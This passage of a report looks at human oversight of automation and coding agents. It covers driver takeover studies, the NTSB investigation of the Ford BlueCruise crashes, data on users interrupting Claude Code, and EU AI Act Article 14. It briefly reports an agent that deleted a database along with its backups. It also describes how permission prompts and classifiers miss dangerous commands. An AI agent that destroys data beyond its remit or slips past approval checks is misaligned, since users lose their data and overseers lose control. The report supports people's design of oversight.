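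Before showing which database it has selected for deletion, an agent could ask the user to name the one they want deleted. A mismatch would then be obvious, and a user who couldn't name the database would realize they weren't ready to approve the command. This could work for a single important step, but few users would accept it for forty file moves.

### Changing the level of automation

Kaber and Endsley hoped to keep people involved by choosing an intermediate level of automation that left some functions to them. The 2014 meta-analysis only partly supports this approach. It found no level below which automation had benefits without drawbacks, and each increase seemed to add some of both. For practice, it mainly suggested keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over.

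The level of automation could also change during the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. A more ambitious system would detect signs that the operator is struggling and adjust the automation in response. To test whether such signs exist, Griffiths and colleagues paused their simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

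Some of the answers predicted how students handled the next failure. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed; for fatigue, the figure was 1.4. Higher trust was associated with better results, which is surprising if trust makes people complacent. The researchers suggest that students' trust may have risen as they learned to predict the software's mistakes.

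These signals aren't reliable enough to control anything yet. In the group's earlier experiment with the same kind of automation, workload made no difference and rising trust slowed people down. It is also unclear what a system should do about an overloaded operator, since reducing automation gives them more work and increasing it leaves them less involved in the task. Nobody's level of automation changed during the experiment, so it tested whether the signals could show when to adjust automation, but not whether adjusting it would help. A real controller can't stop to fill in a questionnaire every three minutes, so Griffiths and colleagues suggest using eye tracking or heart rate instead.

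### Planting test cases

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners find out at once whether they noticed the weapon, and the airport learns who needs more training. An agent's developer could do the same with permission prompts. The August study shows this is technically easy, since the vendor changed only the text on the screen. But the study used planted commands to measure attention, and did not test whether planting them regularly would improve attention.

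Bainbridge warned that if designers deliberately make the computer fail more often, operators will stop trusting it. Telling the user that a command was a test as soon as they have answered would reduce that problem, because they would know that the agent hadn't really proposed it.

The frequency of planted commands also matters. Suppose a developer answers 50 prompts a day, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. They will see a real danger about once every 20 working days. With one planted command a day, 20 out of every 21 alarming prompts will be tests. The developer will get much more practice at noticing alarming prompts but may also come to assume that each one is a test, which is harmless as long as they still block it.

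### Loss of skill

Attention won't help someone who no longer knows how to do the job. According to Bainbridge, an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may now perform like an inexperienced operator. When the readings then look odd, they can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they misjudged their last action. People also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

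Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn to run the process by hand. A simulator can maintain some skills, but it can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as known emergencies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

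Evidence from medicine suggests that the loss can happen quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

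The drop may have other causes. The study was observational, and the patients examined without the software afterwards may have differed from those examined before. The centres were also busier, doing about 1,380 examinations in the second period, including those with the software, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively after getting used to waiting for the software to mark something. Such habits could be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a patient examined without the software would be no better off.

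### Whether the person improves the result

If people miss most of the dangerous commands they review, having them there may not improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved making a decision than on those that involved creating something, though far fewer experiments had studied creative tasks.

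A person overseeing an AI can make the results worse. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and its user 70%. If the user can't tell when the AI is wrong and overrules it in a random fifth of cases, together they will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. A user who approves everything gets 90%, the same as the AI alone. Overruling helps only if the user picks cases in which they are more likely to be right than the AI is.

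In the August study, the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked. The two tended to overlook the same commands, so adding the testers helped less than it would have if they had missed different ones.

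People can remain useful as models improve. In the maze game that Li and colleagues designed, the models that could solve mazes reliably still usually gave the person the first move when the person's route was shorter. In those games, the person's piece started five moves from the target and the model's started seven away, so letting the person move could save two turns. The models didn't need help with the maze itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved all 50 test mazes alone by the shortest route.

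However, the person contributed mainly a position on the board and little judgement. The model could see the whole maze, while the person could see only the part around their own piece. Whenever a model handed over a move on the first turn, it recommended a direction. People could ignore the recommendation, but they seldom had reason to because their view was so limited.

A user of a coding agent can contribute knowledge of what they meant. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, its classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, "Clean up the PR" asks the agent to tidy a proposed set of code changes, but the classifier could interpret it as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects. The user could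 quickly clarify the request if the question reached them while they were still reading.

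## Taking back control

A user who sees a coding agent about to overwrite a project's shared history can stop it with one keypress. They then have to work out what it has already changed and repair anything it left half finished. Drivers face a similar problem when they take over from an automated car, and researchers have timed these takeovers in more than a hundred experiments.

### The steps of a takeover

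To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then restore steady control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence for drivers, who also need time to move their hands and feet back to the controls. The steps can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what has happened.

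| Step | Driver of a partly automated car | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that the car isn't slowing for the traffic ahead | Sees a command aimed at the wrong database |
| Understanding | Judges the gap, the closing speed and the traffic alongside | Works out what the agent has already changed |
| Deciding | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Chooses between redirecting the agent and stopping it |
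| Acting | Brakes or steers | Interrupts the agent |
| Stabilizing | Settles at a safe speed and distance | Restores lost data and completes or reverses half-finished steps |

Either the operator or the system can start a takeover, and in cars the level of automation largely determines which one should. At level 2 on SAE International's scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without waiting for a request. At level 3, the driver may do something else, such as read, while the system monitors the road and requests a takeover when it reaches its limits.

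A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, provided that the system has recognized it. At level 2, drivers often have to notice the problem themselves, so they may never take over if they have stopped paying attention.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a request, or an event that called for a takeover, to the driver's first intervention. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 82 metres. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

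The researchers also estimated how various factors affect takeover time. Their baseline was an urgent situation in a car at level 3 or above, with an audible warning. The driver was looking away from the road at something they weren't holding, and didn't have to consider other traffic.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Vibration added to the warning | 1.80 s |
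| Driver has to consider other road users | 2.58 s |
| No sound in the warning | 2.66 s |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

In experiments that directly compared the two conditions, holding a device added even more time, 1.33 seconds on average. Moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than perceiving and processing the warning. People took over 1.41 seconds faster after warnings with sound or vibration than after purely visual ones, but only a few studies made that comparison.

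Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over. Experiments that repeat the task may therefore make people look quicker than they would be in their first real emergency. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and some averages left out people who never responded.

Real cars can give quite different results. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

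An average is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a few people take much longer than the rest. Suppose nine drivers out of ten respond in 2.5 seconds, and the tenth has to put away a laptop and takes 9 seconds. The average is 3.15 seconds. Five seconds' warning is well above that average but still too short for one driver in ten.

Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more warning time than they need improves takeovers, but that an excessive amount makes them worse. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need to take over in the current situation and adding a buffer. This depends on a good prediction, since a system that fails to detect the laptop would still give the tenth driver too little time.

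### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Takeover time ends with the driver's first intervention, so it doesn't measure how well the driver controls the car afterwards. Several studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver was in an emergency.

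The time drivers take to get their hands on the wheel is an even weaker measure. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready varied little between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. Many researchers therefore count a takeover only when the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, though a driver who meets this threshold may still be steering in the wrong direction.

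*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes studies in which drivers with better awareness of the situation put their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not always take over sooner or control the car better. Mental stress made takeovers worse. A display that helps drivers understand the situation may therefore help little if reading it adds to their mental load.

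### Takeovers that drivers start

Most of these experiments measured responses to a request, but drivers of level 2 cars often take over without one. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or continued following another car, leaving out those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

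In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers started doing so before the system disengaged. A takeover therefore often begins before the car's log switches from automated to manual.

The danger also continues after the driver switches the system off. A common measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres a second, it is 5 seconds. If the driver switches the system off and doesn't brake for a second, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and the time to collision to 4 seconds.

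Light braking may not be enough to reverse the decline. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when

deceleration > (closing speed)² / gap

At the moment of takeover, this required 6²/30 = 1.2 metres per second squared. A second later it requires 6²/24 = 1.5.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

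Even if the drivers responded well, the danger would have kept increasing at first, because the gap between the cars shrinks until someone brakes hard enough. A system that stops helping as soon as the driver touches the brake therefore stops while the danger is still increasing. Wang and Zhou recommend continuing to assess the risk of collision while the driver's braking builds up.

They also modelled how people braked after taking over and compared this with how the automated system had approached the vehicle ahead. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster, for the size of the gap, than the model predicted a human driver would. Drivers seem to step in when the car drives less cautiously than they would. The recordings come from people who had fitted their cars with openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system. These people may pay more attention to automation than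 most drivers.

### What happens if the driver doesn't respond

A system that requests takeovers must also handle the case where the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for this in automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. The regulation originally covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour in a single lane, mainly for traffic jams. The later version raises the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and also allows lane changes, according to *ALKS* from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

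The regulation calls the system's request a transition demand. According to the copy published by MarkLines, any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving, such as a film, must suspend that activity as soon as the system issues the demand. If the driver doesn't respond appropriately, the system must be able to bring the car to a stop. The driver can also override the system at any time.

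Suspending the film removes a distraction and makes the demand harder to miss, though it can't make the driver put down a phone. If the driver doesn't answer, the car eventually stops, which protects a driver who is asleep or ill.

This fallback is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some risk remains because traffic coming from behind can endanger a car that has stopped on a motorway. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists the higher speed limit and provisions for such manoeuvres among the amendments that came into force in January 2023.

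A separate UN regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which support the driver without fully taking over the driving task. The driver remains responsible for driving.

### Two crashes without a takeover

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free level 2 system. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 miles an hour at night when a car ahead quickly changed lanes to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Ford recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact.

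The NTSB found that the Ford driver was distracted by the car's infotainment system and relied too much on the automation. The takeover failed because the driver did not notice that it was needed. The car monitored where the driver was looking, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for its distraction alert.

If such a timer allows five seconds, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.5 seconds and at the road for half a second without triggering the alert, while watching the road only a tenth of the time. At the Ford's speed, the car would travel about 150 metres during each look at the screen.

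Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was travelling at 72.4 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. According to the NTSB, the driver failed to respond because of a combination of substance use, speeding and disengagement from driving, the last probably due to a phone and overreliance on the automation. The monitoring system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so a driver could look at a phone held there without getting an alert.

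Just before the Philadelphia crash, the driver of a Hyundai noticed the same stationary cars in time to swerve around them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

The NTSB also criticized Ford's system for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and for not requiring speed-limiting assistance to be on during partial automation. Shepardson reports that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". Crash investigations show that a driver with working brakes and full authority to use them may never touch the pedal. We can't use them to estimate how often drivers fail to take over, because they don't include drivers who brake in time.

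### Interrupting a coding agent

Users of coding agents have more time to step in than drivers do, and many let the agent work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often people stepped in while using Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

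People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for its own stops in 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common ones.

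| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
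| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of Claude's stops were permission requests. Many of the others were questions about how to do the work, which the user might have found hard to settle in advance. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may still have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

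At least 19% of interruptions happened because users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements, so an interruption does not always mean that the agent has made a mistake.

### Active monitoring or late correction

Anthropic suggests that experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs to change, instead of approving each action. Their higher rate of interruptions would then be a sign of active monitoring.

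The same figures could also mean that people are making the same corrections later. Suppose Claude makes a noticeable mistake in nine turns out of 100. A new user who reviews every action before it runs rejects four of these mistakes at the prompt and interrupts Claude for the other five. An experienced user who has switched off the prompts notices those four only after Claude has acted, and interrupts for all nine. If rejections at the prompt don't count as interruptions, the interruption rate is 5% for the new user and 9% for the experienced one, although both notice the same mistakes.

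Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks, as Anthropic points out. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session.

The Decoder was more sceptical, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They interrupt only 9% of turns, and the study doesn't measure how many of the other turns needed a correction. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

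To distinguish monitoring from late correction, researchers would need to know how long after a mistake people interrupted and how many mistakes they missed. The defaults have also changed since the study. Many new users now start in auto mode, with far fewer prompts, so the difference between them and experienced users may have shrunk.

### What makes an interruption useful

Correcting an agent late does little harm if the user can reverse what it did in the meantime. One way is to return to a checkpoint, a saved state of the work. Programmers often use Git, a version-control program, for this. If an agent spoils some files, the user can restore them from an earlier commit. But Git can't undo changes to a database outside the project or recall an email the agent has sent.

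A checkpoint also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, an agent reportedly deleted the backups as well as the database, so stopping it afterwards wouldn't have brought the data back.

Undoing individual actions can be better than returning to a checkpoint. Suppose an agent has been sorting a downloads folder while the user edits a lease in the same folder. Restoring the whole folder would put misplaced files back but erase the user's edits, while undoing only the agent's moves would keep those edits. To do this, the software has to record which changes the agent made.

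Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer bookings from an old database to a new one. If it deletes each booking before copying it, an interruption between the two steps loses a booking, whereas copying first would leave a duplicate, which is much easier to fix. Within a single database, a transaction can prevent both problems by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

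The stop command also has to reach everything the agent started. An agent may have launched a script on another server, and the script could keep deleting files after the agent has stopped.

Next, the user needs a readable account of the work. The full log of a 45-minute turn might contain hundreds of commands. A short list of what has changed, what is unfinished and what the user can't reverse would be more helpful, with the log available for checking. Such a list might have helped the Magentic-UI users who lost track of the agent's work. The software should compile it from recorded actions, because an agent's own summary may leave something out.

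Some actions can't be undone. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, few enough for the user to read a permission request for each.

The 0.8% is a rough estimate, because Claude judged each action separately and some may have been tests. Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible if there is a backup, and an agent that can't see whether one exists may misjudge the risk.

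Some irreversible steps can be delayed so that the person has time to cancel them. Email programs with an "undo send" button do this by holding each message for a few seconds before sending it. An agent could do the same, but the delay has to suit how often the person checks on it. Thirty seconds is enough for someone watching the screen but too short for someone who checks every 45 minutes.

### The stop button in EU law

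The EU AI Act makes the ability to intervene a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
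- stay aware that they may come to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state

The last requirement covers the state the system halts in as well as the button. A system that loses a booking whenever someone stops it arguably has no safe state to halt in, even if the button works. The article doesn't define a safe state, which would be different for a database and a vehicle.

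Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues against such rules, saying they would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. It thinks regulators should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the system and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument. Being able to intervene isn't enough either, since the Ford drivers could do so throughout.

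As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The legal site Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It adds that the law will presume that providers who follow the published standards meet the corresponding obligations.

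Even then, the rules will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. For example, a company that puts a standalone high-risk system on the market in November 2027, and sells it only to private customers, won't have to meet Article 14's requirement for a stop button until it significantly changes the design.
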